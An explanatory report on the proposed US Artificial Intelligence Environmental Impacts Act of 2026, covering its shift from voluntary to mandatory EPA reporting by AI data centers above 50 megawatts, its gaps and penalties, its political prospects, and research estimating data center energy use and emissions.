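# The Barragán and Beyer bill on environmental reporting by AI data centers

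## The bill, its sponsors and its prospects in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 is a bill in the US Congress that would require operators of large AI data centers to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. EPA would publish the reports online, leaving out confidential commercial information, and could penalize operators that failed to file. The bill would also give EPA one year to study the environmental effects of AI as a whole, and would have a federal standards agency convene a group to work out how to measure them. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia introduced the bill in the House with Representative Nanette Barragán of California on 8 June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the Senate companion the next day. All three are Democrats.

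Neither chamber has passed the bill. Both versions are still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The text now matters mainly as a draft for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers but President Donald Trump, a Republican, can still veto legislation.

### Data centers, megawatts and the agencies involved

A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. AI data centers hold large numbers of specialized chips, used mainly for training and inference. In training, the computers create a model by processing enormous amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. One training run for a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. In inference, the computers run the finished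 model whenever someone asks a chatbot a question or a program sends it a task. The bill covers both, so a site that only runs finished models would also have to report.

Under the bill, an AI data center has a maximum rated power capacity or total peak load above 50 megawatts. A site that drew 50 megawatts continuously for a year would use 438,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, roughly the yearly consumption of 40,000 American homes. Because the threshold applies to capacity or peak load, a site that runs well below 50 megawatts for most of the year could still qualify. Buildings on connected sites are counted together, so three 20-megawatt halls on one campus would count as a single 60-megawatt AI data center.

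Two ratios recur in arguments over what operators should disclose. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.3, cooling and other overheads use 0.3 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters of water used on site per kilowatt-hour used by the computing equipment. At a WUE of 1, a site with 50 megawatts of computing equipment running all year uses 438 million liters. The bill names PUE among the figures that operators would report. For water it uses the broader phrase "consumption and intensity", and WUE is one way to express the intensity.

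Under the bill, EPA, the federal regulator for air and water pollution, would write the reporting rules, receive the reports and publish them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards but, unlike EPA, has little experience regulating companies. It would convene a consortium on measurement, with members from Indian Tribes, local governments, universities, civil society and industry. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects the government's energy statistics. The bill gives EIA no task of its own, but the agency is preparing a separate survey of data centers. People who would prefer a narrower collection of data use that survey as their starting point.

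### From a voluntary system to a mandatory one

Markey first introduced the legislation on 1 February 2024, as S. 3732. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who has since left Congress, introduced the House companion, H.R. 7197, the same day. LegiScan's *US HB7197* (2024) lists the two as the same bill. Eshoo had three cosponsors, all Democrats: Beyer, Dean Phillips of Minnesota and Mike Levin of California. ProPublica's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* (2024) lists the House bill's latest major action as its referral to the House Subcommittee on Environment, Manufacturing, and Critical Materials on 2 February 2024. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

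The 2024 text was much less demanding of companies. It directed NIST to build a reporting system for any company or other body that chose to take part. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the text did not define which data centers it covered, set a power threshold or establish penalties. A voluntary system does not need these provisions, since companies can choose not to report. Most of what the sponsors added two years later follows from making reporting mandatory, because a legal duty has to apply to identifiable companies and someone has to enforce it.

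| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Bill numbers | S. 3732 and H.R. 7197 | S. 4727 and H.R. 9183 |
| Introduced | 1 February 2024 | 8 June 2026 (House), 9 June 2026 (Senate) |
| Lead sponsors | Markey and Eshoo | Markey and Beyer |
| Reporting | Voluntary | Mandatory, every year |
| Agency in charge of reporting | NIST | EPA |
| Size threshold | None | Above 50 megawatts |
| Penalty for not reporting | None | EPA may fine an operator whose report is six months overdue |
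| Deadline for EPA's study | Two years | One year |
| NIST consortium on measurement | Yes | Yes |

The consortium is the main part of the 2024 bill that the new version keeps unchanged. It would originally have helped prepare a voluntary reporting system. Under the new bill, EPA would have to consult it when writing rules that bind every operator above the threshold, so its technical choices would have more influence.

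The sponsors present even the mandatory version as a beginning. In a 9 June announcement from Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey called transparency from data center companies "the first step toward protecting communities". Nine organizations endorsed the bill in the same announcement, including Public Citizen, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

The bill has had less support inside Congress, all of it from Democrats. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, a page from a company that tracks legislation, shows five House cosponsors as of late June. Barragán signed on at introduction, and Alma Adams of North Carolina, Adriano Espaillat of New York, Levin, and Mike Quigley of Illinois joined on 15 June. In the Senate, Markey had four cosponsors from the first day: Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, Ron Wyden of Oregon, Cory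 Booker of New Jersey and Peter Welch of Vermont. Counting Beyer and Markey, 11 of the 535 voting members of Congress had formally backed it.

Congress's official record of H.R. 9183 lists referrals to two House committees, first Science, Space, and Technology and then Energy and Commerce, each to consider the parts within its jurisdiction. The Science Committee oversees NIST, and Energy and Commerce handles most clean air law. The record of S. 4727 lists only one referral, to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, on which Markey sits.

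### The midterms and the return of interest in the bill

The bill attracted little notice over the summer. Its position changed with the midterm election of 3 November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate. Data centers had been a campaign issue. Sierra Magazine's *The Data Center Buildout Will Soon Face Congressional Opposition*, published on 23 November, counted 47 ballot measures about data centers on election day alone, and voters chose restrictions in almost every one. The magazine belongs to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and its interpretation of the results is not neutral, but the count itself is lopsided. Because the measures concerned restrictions on building, they are good evidence that many voters dislike data centers, but little evidence of whether those voters want an annual report to EPA.

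On 27 November Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication on internet policy, brought the bill back into the news with an article comparing the 2024 and 2026 texts. The article reported no new step by Congress, but said that, with Democrats about to take over the House, the shift from voluntary to mandatory reporting had become "a live question" for the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Barragán sits. It also previewed the publication's 1 December conference in Washington, where Barragán and Markey were both due to speak.

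Barragán argued for the bill in the speech, saying that voluntary reporting had left communities without a clear account of what the facilities do to their surroundings (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*). "For community input to mean something, people need clear information," she said. One example was Memphis, Tennessee, where an AI data center ran dozens of gas turbines for months without air permits. Another was Vernon, an industrial city next to Los Angeles that joins Barragán's district in January under California's new map. Businesses near a data center there have seen their electricity bills rise and wonder whether the facility is the cause.

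Vernon is an awkward example for the bill because a data center under construction there may be too small to be covered. Saxena notes that its developer puts its secured power capacity at 49.5 megawatts, just under the bill's 50-megawatt threshold. If its rated capacity and peak load stay at that level, and it does not form part of a larger connected site, its operator would not have to report to EPA even if the bill became law. Because the site is still under construction, it is probably not the one that local businesses suspect of raising their utility bills.

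Markey spoke later the same day and included data centers in a six-part AI agenda that also covers children, workers, health care, civil rights and the sharing of AI's wealth. Markey said that the midterms were a referendum on AI and the data centers behind it, and that voters will stay unsatisfied if their representatives come back in two years with nothing to show (Saxena, *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act*, 2026). That gives Democrats a reason to pass legislation on data centers, but it is less certain that they will pass a reporting bill, because the election also encouraged people who want to go further. Two weeks after the vote, Food & Water Watch, which had endorsed the reporting bill in June, organized a rally outside the Capitol where House members and campaigners called for a national moratorium on data centers.

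### What happens on 3 January 2027

A Congress lasts two years, and unfinished bills do not carry over to the next one. To become law in its present form, the bill would have to clear its committees, pass both chambers in identical wording and reach the president before this Congress ends on 3 January. Almost no time remains. In remarks about a different bill, Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, said on 1 December that the calendar held only "10 more legislative days" (Broadband Breakfast, *Broadband and AI Videos Coming Online*, 2026). After 3 January, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill under new numbers, gather cosponsors again and wait for new committee referrals. They could also change the text, as they did between 2024 and 2026.

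The bill would have friendlier leadership in the next Congress. Democrats take control of the House and the Senate when it convenes, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), and Hakeem Jeffries of New York is in line to be Speaker. Committee chairs, who come from the majority party, decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, announced a bid for its chair the morning after the election. In the announcement, Lofgren called for "responsible regulations for AI" alongside support for innovation, but did not mention data centers (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). Barragán will be in the majority on the Energy and Commerce Committee.

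The bill will also have competition from inside the party. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat who sits on Energy and Commerce too, said at the same conference that he plans to combine several proposals into one "mega data center bill" in the new Congress. According to Saxena's *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (2026), the package would make developers pay for the power and grid equipment their sites need, require them to disclose their water use, address environmental impacts, ban secrecy agreements with public officials, and provide for the return of land after a data center closes.

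Landsman already has four bills pending. One, on electricity rates, uses the same 50-megawatt threshold as the Beyer and Barragán bill. Another would have EPA seek an agreement with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study the effects of data centers on health and the environment. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved a third in July, when Republicans ran it, on meetings between regulators, utilities and consumer advocates about household bills. The reporting bill is not among the four. It could be added to the package, which would give it many more supporters than it has found alone. But Landsman's outline already includes a water disclosure rule and a federal study, and party leaders short of time might decide that these make the reporting bill unnecessary.

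New committees could further complicate the bill's route through Congress. Barragán said that House Democrats are weighing a select committee on AI, and the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) that Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails soon after taking over. Select committees usually investigate and make recommendations but leave standing committees to approve bills, so a new one might give the reporting bill a public hearing without bringing it closer to a vote.

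Control of the Senate will not be enough to pass the bill there, because most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The Ratepayer Protection Act fell short this autumn, 57 to 43, although the House had passed it 417 to 3. The reporting bill, which would require a yearly filing with EPA, would need Republican votes, and no Republican had signed either version by the end of June. Republicans have backed other data center bills, especially those about electricity costs. Tom Barrett, a Republican from Michigan, joined Landsman on a bill against secrecy agreements, so there is some Republican interest in openness about data centers.

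If Congress passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. His term runs until 20 January 2029, slightly longer than the next Congress. The administration's record gives the sponsors little encouragement. According to Senator Markey's office, then EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin decided in September 2025 to let major polluting facilities, including data centers, start early construction work before they had their air permits. Trump did sign a bipartisan law on 3 December 2026 that speeds federal permits and includes provisions on the grid costs of data centers, and he praised its support from both parties. But that law gave the administration the faster construction it wanted. A stand-alone reporting bill offers nothing comparable in return, and its chances of becoming law before 2029 look poor. They would be better if the bill were part of a similar,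 larger bargain.

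## What the bill would require of operators and agencies

The bill has seven short sections. The first two contain a title and 14 findings, which have no legal force. The other five set out the definitions, EPA's study, the NIST consortium, the annual reports and a final report to Congress. All of the duties concern information, so an operator that reported its power and water use could go on using as much as its permits and contracts allow. The last finding is only that transparency and accurate metrics "may help mitigate" the environmental damage from AI's growth.

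The House and Senate versions appear to match in substance. In the U.S. Congress record, H.R. 9183 has exactly the same official title as S. 4727. Broadband Breakfast's account of the House text includes the same threshold, reports and penalty clause as the Senate text, and PRIA's summary of the House text matches the Senate text on the study, the consortium and the joint report. The quotations below come from the Senate version published by the U.S. Congress.

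### Which sites would count

The bill defines an AI data center by location, size and use. It must be a facility or group of facilities on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". Its capacity or peak load must exceed 50 megawatts, and it must house and operate infrastructure for AI "inference, training, pre-training, fine-tuning, or deployment at scale". Pre-training is the long first stage of training a model, and fine-tuning is a shorter stage that adapts the model to particular work.

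If one company ran AI models in two adjoining 30-megawatt buildings, it would therefore have to report. If two rival companies ran one building each, it is less clear whether either would have to. The definition does not require common ownership, so the pair would still be an AI data center, but the duty to report falls on "an entity that operates" one, and neither company would operate the whole. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest AI data centers through satellite images and permits, avoids this problem in its database by grouping buildings only if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 kilometers apart. The bill sets no distance limit, and "otherwise connected" could mean a shared substation, a private road or a fiber cable.

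A single site with a total peak load of 40 megawatts would not have to report, even if every chip in it ran AI, but data center companies count megawatts in two ways. Cleanview, a company that tracks American energy projects, defines power capacity as the electricity a campus can draw from the grid and IT capacity as the part that reaches the servers and chips (*Data centers in the United States*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that total facility power is 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power, so a site with 40 megawatts of IT capacity would need between 48 and 60 megawatts in all. The bill appears to use the larger figure, since it refers to "total" peak load and does not deduct cooling. On that reading, the threshold is somewhere between 33 and 42 megawatts of IT capacity, and some sites advertised as 40 megawatts would have to report.

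It is hardest to tell whether the bill covers a large site that does only a little AI work. Suppose a 60-megawatt site uses 57 megawatts for websites and file storage and 3 megawatts for AI chips. The size condition applies to the whole facility, and the bill sets no minimum share for AI. If the words "at scale" apply only to "deployment", 3 megawatts of inference would be enough to make the operator report on all 60. If they apply to every activity on the list, the operator could argue that 3 megawatts is not "at scale" and that it does not have to report. The bill also uses a 2020 law's definition of AI, which covers most software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That includes the systems that rank social media posts and choose advertisements.

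EPA would probably have to resolve this in its rules, and the choice would affect many sites. Cleanview does not label campuses as AI or non-AI, because most new ones can serve both AI and ordinary cloud computing. A broad reading would be easier to enforce, since operators could not avoid reporting by moving AI work between buildings. But many reports would then describe the effects of computing in general, with no way to tell how much of the electricity or water went to AI.

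It can also be unclear who must report when a data center is leased. One company may own the building, another may run its power and cooling, and a third may own the chips inside. The bill puts the duty on whoever "operates" the AI data center but doesn't define that word. Ownership alone would not be enough. Meta, for example, owns only 20 percent of Hyperion, its campus under construction in Louisiana, and leases it from funds that Blue Owl Capital manages, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). If Meta runs the campus, it would file the report instead of the funds.

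Reporting duties are harder to assign in colocation, where a landlord runs the building and rents space to companies that bring their own servers. The landlord knows how much electricity and water the building uses and how often the backup generators run, while the tenants know how much work their chips do and when they throw them away. The bill calls for both kinds of figures from "the operator" without explaining how landlord and tenants would divide the job. EPA could treat them as joint operators, or choose one and make it collect figures from the other. The bill lists "user ownership and leasing arrangements" among the subjects of EPA's study, but that part of the study concerns how leasing affects the environment, not who should file.

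### How many sites pass 50 megawatts

There is no official list of American data centers above 50 megawatts, and Cleanview notes that the government has no database of data centers of any size. The bill would not make operators register, so EPA would have to work out for itself which companies were required to report.

The best current count is Cleanview's, which on 5 December 2026 listed 662 operating data center campuses in the United States, 305 under construction and 798 planned. Counting by campus suits the bill because the bill also groups neighboring buildings together, but Cleanview's public totals do not show how many campuses exceed 50 megawatts.

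A rough estimate has to combine other figures. Dataconomy's *data center power demand to triple by 2035* (2025) reports that 10 percent of data centers use more than 50 megawatts. Pew Research Center (2026) gives regional totals from Data Center Map, a commercial directory, that add up to 3,068 existing data centers in the United States, and Axios puts the number at about 4,000. A tenth of those totals would be roughly 300 to 400 sites.

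That range could be too high or too low. Directories often list several rooms in one building as separate data centers, which inflates the total. But the 10 percent figure seems to describe the power sites use, while the bill also counts the power they could use. According to Dataconomy, data centers run at about 59 percent of capacity, so a site with a capacity of 50 megawatts would use about 30 megawatts on average. If the figure does describe average use, it misses many sites that would have to report.

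As a check, an earlier count by Cleanview (2026) listed 751 operating data centers in June, with a combined capacity of 31,255 megawatts, or an average of about 42 megawatts each. If 300 of them exceeded 50 megawatts, those 300 could average no more than 104 megawatts, even if all the others had no capacity. That is possible, but several campuses already exceed 500 megawatts, so a count well above 300 would be hard to reconcile with the total. A fair estimate is about 300 operating sites above the threshold, with a range of 200 to 400.

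Cleanview's lists include cryptocurrency mines, some of them very large, which would fall outside the bill unless they also did AI work. The low estimate comes from Epoch AI's database, which has 99 large AI data centers worldwide. The five American states with the most entries account for 37 of them, and a few of the 99 are smaller than 50 megawatts. Epoch AI studies the largest sites and does not try to list every one, so its count is a minimum.

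The number of data centers above the 50-megawatt threshold would grow quickly. Axios gives an average capacity of 62 megawatts for large projects now in the pipeline, compared with about 34 megawatts for a typical Virginia site at the end of 2024. Dataconomy expects the average data center opening over the next decade to need more than 100 megawatts. The threshold may exempt most data centers today, but it would exempt far fewer of the new ones. If most of the 305 campuses under construction exceed it, the number of sites above the threshold could roughly double before the first reports arrived.

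Each operator would file one report on all of its AI data centers, so EPA would receive fewer reports than there are sites. The biggest technology companies would each have to report on many sites. When it prepared a voluntary pilot survey in March, EIA (2026) identified 196 companies that run data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. That count includes companies whose sites are all too small for the bill to cover.

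### What the reports would contain

The bill requires operators to describe "the full range of environmental impacts" of their AI data centers. EPA would decide what that means in practice, but its rules would have to include guidelines on how to calculate and report the following:

- energy, including electricity use and capacity, the mix of energy sources, the amounts from the grid, on-site generation and backup systems, PUE, performance per watt, energy reuse and "carbon intensity per task"
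- water consumption and intensity
- local air and water pollution
- electronic waste over the full life of AI models and hardware
- local noise and light pollution
- other positive and negative impacts of AI use that EPA chooses to add

Performance per watt is the amount of computing a machine does for each watt of power. Energy reuse usually means using waste heat, for example to warm nearby buildings. Carbon intensity per task is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted by one unit of AI work, such as answering a question.

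The list covers energy in much more detail than anything else. It mentions water in a single phrase, which doesn't distinguish drinking water from recycled water, or a wet month from a drought. It also doesn't specify whether operators would count the water that power plants use to generate their electricity. Axios estimates that this indirect use is roughly 12 times what data centers use directly, so including it would make a typical total about 13 times as large. A figure for direct use is probably more helpful to a town worried about its own reservoir, because the power plant may draw its water from elsewhere.

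More basically, the bill is unclear about whether the reports would give separate figures for each site. An operator's report would cover "the artificial intelligence data centers of the relevant entity", and no clause expressly requires a breakdown by site. But the items on local pollution, noise and light would make little sense without one, and EPA would have to collect enough detail to verify that each report is accurate and complete. EPA could therefore require site-level figures, and probably should, though a company might argue that national totals for energy and water would satisfy the law. A rival proposal from the office of Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, avoids this ambiguity by requiring energy and water figures "with respect to each data center" with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts.

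The most surprising omission is total greenhouse gas emissions. EPA's study would have to examine direct emissions, such as those from a site's own turbines, indirect emissions from the electricity it buys, and emissions from the wider value chain, such as chip manufacturing. The list for the annual reports includes only carbon intensity per task, which cannot show whether total emissions are rising or falling. If an operator halved its emissions per task while its customers tripled the number of tasks, its total emissions would rise by half. Readers could calculate the total if they knew how many tasks the site had performed, but the list does not include that number either.

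They could make a rougher estimate from the site's electricity use and mix of energy sources. EPA could also require a total, either as part of the "full range" of impacts or through the open-ended last item on the list. But the bill would not expressly require one, so an administration that did not want the figure published could leave it out.

Operators also would not have to report effects on household electricity bills, although three of the bill's 14 findings concern electricity prices and EPA would have to examine energy costs in its study. Businesses in Vernon that wonder whether a nearby data center has raised their bills could learn from its report how much power it used, if it was large enough to file one. They would still need the utility or its regulator to explain how that demand affected prices. The reports also would not have to cover land use or the effects of mining and manufacturing,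 except for electronic waste. These omissions are easier to defend, because an operator may know very little about how its suppliers make their chips.

The last item would let EPA ask about the positive and negative impacts of AI use. The bill's findings cite examples such as better energy efficiency and faster pollution from activities that AI helps expand. A company that rents out computing power often doesn't know what its customers do with it, so EPA could collect general claims from operators but would struggle to verify them.

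### Planned sites

Operators would not have to report on a site that is only planned or still being built, because an AI data center under the bill has to house and operate AI equipment. This would exclude the 798 planned campuses in Cleanview's count and most of the 305 under construction. However, companies usually build campuses in phases, and the duty to report could begin once the first phase was running AI and the site passed 50 megawatts.

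This is a serious gap if the bill is mainly meant to inform local decisions about new data centers. In endorsements published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen argued that communities cannot judge "proposed data centers" when developers hide the details behind secrecy agreements, and Patrice Tomcik of Moms Clean Air Force wrote that families have a right to know what is at stake before officials make decisions. The bill would give these communities no figures for the proposed site. At best, they could look up the same company's existing sites and ask whether the new one would be similar. A separate House bill from LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, the *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026*, addresses this gap by requiring developers to disclose information before they develop an AI-focused site.

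### The order of events

The bill sets firm dates for EPA's study and almost nothing else.

| Step | Who is responsible | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Study of AI's environmental effects | EPA, with five other federal bodies | One year after enactment |
| Public hearings in each EPA region | EPA | One year after enactment |
| Consortium on measurement | NIST | None |
| Reporting rules | EPA | None |
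| First annual reports | Operators | None |
| Publication of the reports | EPA | None |
| Joint report to Congress | EPA, the Energy Department and NIST | Two years after EPA completes the rules |

EPA would carry out the study with the Energy Department, the Interior Department, NIST, the White House science office and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power markets. The study would cover AI as a whole, from mining the raw materials for chips to discarding the chips. EPA would have to consider how the choice of model, hardware, location, cooling system and power source changes AI's environmental effects, and how data centers affect local water and energy supplies during extreme weather. For each issue, it would forecast changes over the next 2, 5 and 10 years. The study would include AI's environmental benefits as well as its harms.

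One year is very little time for all this. EPA would have to hold hearings in each of its ten regions, and the hearings have the same deadline as the finished study, so EPA could legally hold the last ones when the text was nearly complete. The study would also come before the reports, so EPA would have to write it without the data the bill is meant to produce. Because the bill gives EPA no new power to demand figures from companies for the study, the agency would depend largely on existing estimates and whatever operators volunteered.

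NIST's consortium would identify the measurements, methods and standards needed to report AI's environmental effects consistently. It would also catalog or develop open-source tools and recommend ways to reduce harmful effects. Its five groups of members must have equal numbers of representatives, and the consortium must include at least three from different Tribal communities and three from different cities or counties where AI data centers are located. The smallest consortium with only these five groups would therefore have 15 members, three of them from industry. Equal representation would keep companies from outnumbering the other groups, although companies would hold most of the technical information.

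EPA would then write the reporting rules. It would have to consult the consortium, NIST and the Energy Department, publish a draft, take public comments and release the final version. It would not have to accept the consortium's advice, but it would have to wait for NIST to convene the consortium, and NIST would have no deadline for doing so.

The missing deadline for the rules matters most, because operators cannot file a proper report until they know what to put in it. The bill requires annual reports but sets no starting date. If EPA took two years to write the rules, the first reports might arrive in the third year after enactment, and the joint report to Congress could come as late as the fourth. If EPA took six years, every later step would be delayed too. Anyone wanting faster action could sue the agency for unreasonable delay, but such cases are harder to win than those over a missed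 deadline. Durbin's proposal, by contrast, would require operators to begin reporting no later than one year after enactment.

The joint report to Congress would describe the consortium's main findings and the information operators had filed. It would also recommend new laws or agency action to reduce the harm from AI, and uses of AI that have a net environmental benefit. It would be due within two years of the final rules, so it would probably draw on only one or two rounds of annual reports.

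### Penalties and publication

EPA's response to a violation would depend on whether the operator had filed anything. If an operator violated the reporting requirements in any way, EPA "shall seek corrective action". The bill does not define corrective action, but it would presumably begin with a letter telling the operator to file or correct its report. If "no reports" arrived within six months of the due date, EPA "may issue an administrative penalty", a fine it can impose without first going to court.

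Because the clause says "may", EPA could decide not to impose the fine even in the clearest case. Markey's office described the bill as having "fines levied for those that fail to comply", which makes the penalty sound broader and more certain than it is. An operator that filed five months late would face no penalty under this clause. On a literal reading, an operator that filed on time but left out its water use would also face no penalty, because EPA would have received a report. EPA would have to seek a correction, and the bill provides no fine for refusing to make one.

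EPA would set the fine according to the total size of the facilities missing from the operator's reports and the length of the delay. The bill sets no minimum, maximum or daily rate, and does not define size, which could mean megawatts, floor area or something else. A company that left a 600-megawatt site out of its reports could expect a larger fine than one that left out a 60-megawatt site, but the bill does not require the fine to be ten times larger.

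EPA would have to publish the reports "to the maximum extent practicable", with an exception for confidential commercial information. The exception comes from exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which also protects trade secrets and confidential financial information. EPA's rules would have to require operators to prepare their reports in a form suitable for publication, and a separate clause preserves the public's existing right to request records from the agency. The bill does not declare any figure public in advance, so the amount withheld would depend on which figures companies could successfully claim as confidential.

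### Money and state law

The bill authorizes no additional funds, according to Broadband Breakfast. Unless Congress provided more money separately, EPA would have to pay for the study, hearings, rules, website and report checks from its existing budget, and NIST would have to do the same for the consortium. This makes the lack of other deadlines more important, since an understaffed agency tends to first do the work that has a deadline, which here is the study.

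The bill has no provision that preempts, or overrides, state law. States could keep or pass reporting rules with a lower threshold, more detailed questions or fixed fines, and a 40-megawatt site outside the federal system could still have to report to its state. A larger operator might have to file both federal and state reports, each with its own definition of water use. Under Durbin's proposal, operators would report to the states, at least as a first step.

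## The case for a mandatory public report to the EPA

Because the bill's duties concern only information, the case for it depends on whether important facts are missing and whether reports to EPA would supply them. Its supporters argue in four steps:

- Data centers have large effects, many of which fall on particular places.
- Developers keep the details behind nondisclosure agreements.
- The figures that companies choose to publish leave out what neighbors need to know.
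- Only a federal duty would produce figures that people can compare from one site to the next.

Supporters of the bill emphasize different concerns. In the June announcement from Senator Markey's office, Beyer spoke of better data to "identify risks and develop solutions" as AI expands. Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center described communities that are frightened about their water, air and electricity bills, and said many of them already live with other polluting industries. Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the tech industry had "repeatedly worked to hide the full magnitude of these harms". The Natural Resources Defense Council also endorsed the bill, but the announcement does not quote it.

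Some endorsers see the reports as groundwork for regulation. McNamara wants them to "inform the development of rigorous industry requirements", and Camden Weber of the Center for Biological Diversity hopes that Congress will use them to take "aggressive action". This helps explain why groups that want strict limits on data centers support a bill that contains none. The prospect of regulation also gives companies a reason to oppose the bill, even though reporting itself would cost them little.

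### How large and how local the effects are

The local part of the claim is easiest to see in electricity use. Data centers now use about 4.5 percent of the country's electricity (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). That average is a poor guide to Oregon, where their share rose from about 3 percent in 2015 to about 23 percent in 2025, according to research presented to the state and reported in Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026). The same research associates data centers with 96 percent of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025.

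Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that data centers' air pollution and greenhouse gases cause about $25 billion in damage a year, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. People other than the companies and their customers bear these costs. Texas and Virginia account for 30 percent of the total. Nationally, the damage equals about 5 percent of the industry's economic output, but in some regions it exceeds the industry's output.

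Muller also finds that the damage from AI's energy use looks small compared with the productivity gains AI might bring. This is a good argument against banning data centers but a weaker one against reporting, because those who gain are often not those who breathe the pollution. A bigger problem for the bill's supporters is that much of the pollution comes from power plants, which may be far from the data center. A site's report would cover its own turbines and backup generators, but not the air around a coal plant two counties away.

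### Nondisclosure agreements

Eric Masanet, who has studied data center energy use for two decades, told a House Science subcommittee in February 2026 that operators have nondisclosure agreements with utilities and local governments. According to the Bren School at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Masanet teaches, communities often cannot work out for themselves how much power or water a planned site would need before they approve it. Residents at a public hearing have not seen the figures, though local officials may have.

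Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen makes the same complaint in endorsing the bill. Neither Slocum's statement nor the Bren School's account names a town that signed an agreement or estimates how many projects have one, so they are better evidence that the practice exists than that it is common. Landsman and Barrett's bill against secrecy agreements suggests that members of both parties consider the agreements a problem.

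The reporting bill would deal with these agreements only indirectly. A private contract does not excuse a company from a federal duty, so an operator could not cite one to avoid filing. But the bill would not release a mayor or a utility manager from a confidentiality promise made during the project's planning.

### What companies publish by choice

Most American operators do not publish energy and water figures for individual sites. Masanet named three that publish some:

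| Company | Electricity use | Water withdrawals | Water consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes |

Withdrawals are all the water a site takes in, and consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates during cooling. A site that takes in 100 million liters and sends 40 million back to a treatment plant consumes 60 million. No column in the table has a "yes" for all three companies, so even the most open operators cannot all be compared on any one measure. Most other operators publish totals for the whole company or a region, and some publish nothing.

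The supporters' best evidence is that Google publishes water consumption by site and Meta publishes electricity use by site, which shows that disclosure is possible but incomplete. Publishing either figure therefore seems practical for a company of similar size. Requiring companies to publish both would also remove the disadvantage a company faces when it discloses more than its competitors.

Governments are still trying voluntary measures. At the UN climate talks in Turkey on 16 November, the hosts and the International Telecommunication Union launched a pledge for companies and countries to power data centers with clean energy and be more open about their power use, water use and emissions, according to *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (WGAU, 2026), an Associated Press story. Companies that already publish figures could easily sign, but those with the most to hide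 could stay out, just as they could have ignored the voluntary reporting system in the 2024 version of the bill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group not listed among the bill's endorsers, argues that standardized reports would give the public a common way to check companies' climate pledges. Requiring reports would not be enough to make them comparable because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, there is no scientific consensus on how to measure the environmental impacts of AI data centers. Two companies could obey the same law but calculate their figures differently. Whether their reports could be compared would depend on the NIST consortium and EPA's rules.

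The reporting duty could take a different form from the one the bill proposes. Many American operators already report detailed figures for their European sites under an EU directive. States could also write their own rules, though these might differ from state to state. Masanet, the supporters' most useful witness on the missing data, pointed Congress to the Energy Information Administration and the Census Bureau, which collect figures from other industries and publish them without identifying individual sites.

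Reports to EPA would also lag, as voluntary reports do. Masanet complained that companies' sustainability reports cover the previous year and are months out of date by the time analysts can use them. The reports to EPA would be annual too, and the agency would need time to check and publish them.

### What researchers can find out without company data

A Harvard-led study of 403 large American data centers, published in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November, bears on the claim that basic facts are missing. The researchers had no operators' records of electricity use, so they had to estimate it. They put the sites' use at 82 terawatt-hours from May 2024 to April 2025, about 1.8 percent of the country's electricity, and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions at 25.7 million metric tons. WGAU's story compares the emissions with those of Denmark.

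A June preprint of the study, by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, explains the method. The researchers began with 675 sites from a commercial data provider and kept the 403 whose size they could confirm, partly from satellite images. They had power capacities for 397 of these and used a statistical model to estimate the other six. They then calculated each site's electricity use:

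electricity used in a year = power capacity × hours in a year × average load

The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts. Together they could use about 141 terawatt-hours a year at full power. The central assumption is an average load of 58 percent, meaning that the sites use 58 percent of their capacity on average, which reduces the total to about 82 terawatt-hours.

To estimate emissions, the researchers assumed that each data center drew on the power plants in its grid region in proportion to their output. If a coal plant made 10 percent of a region's electricity, it supplied 10 percent of the electricity for each data center there. Under this assumption, fossil fuels provided 54 percent of the data centers' power.

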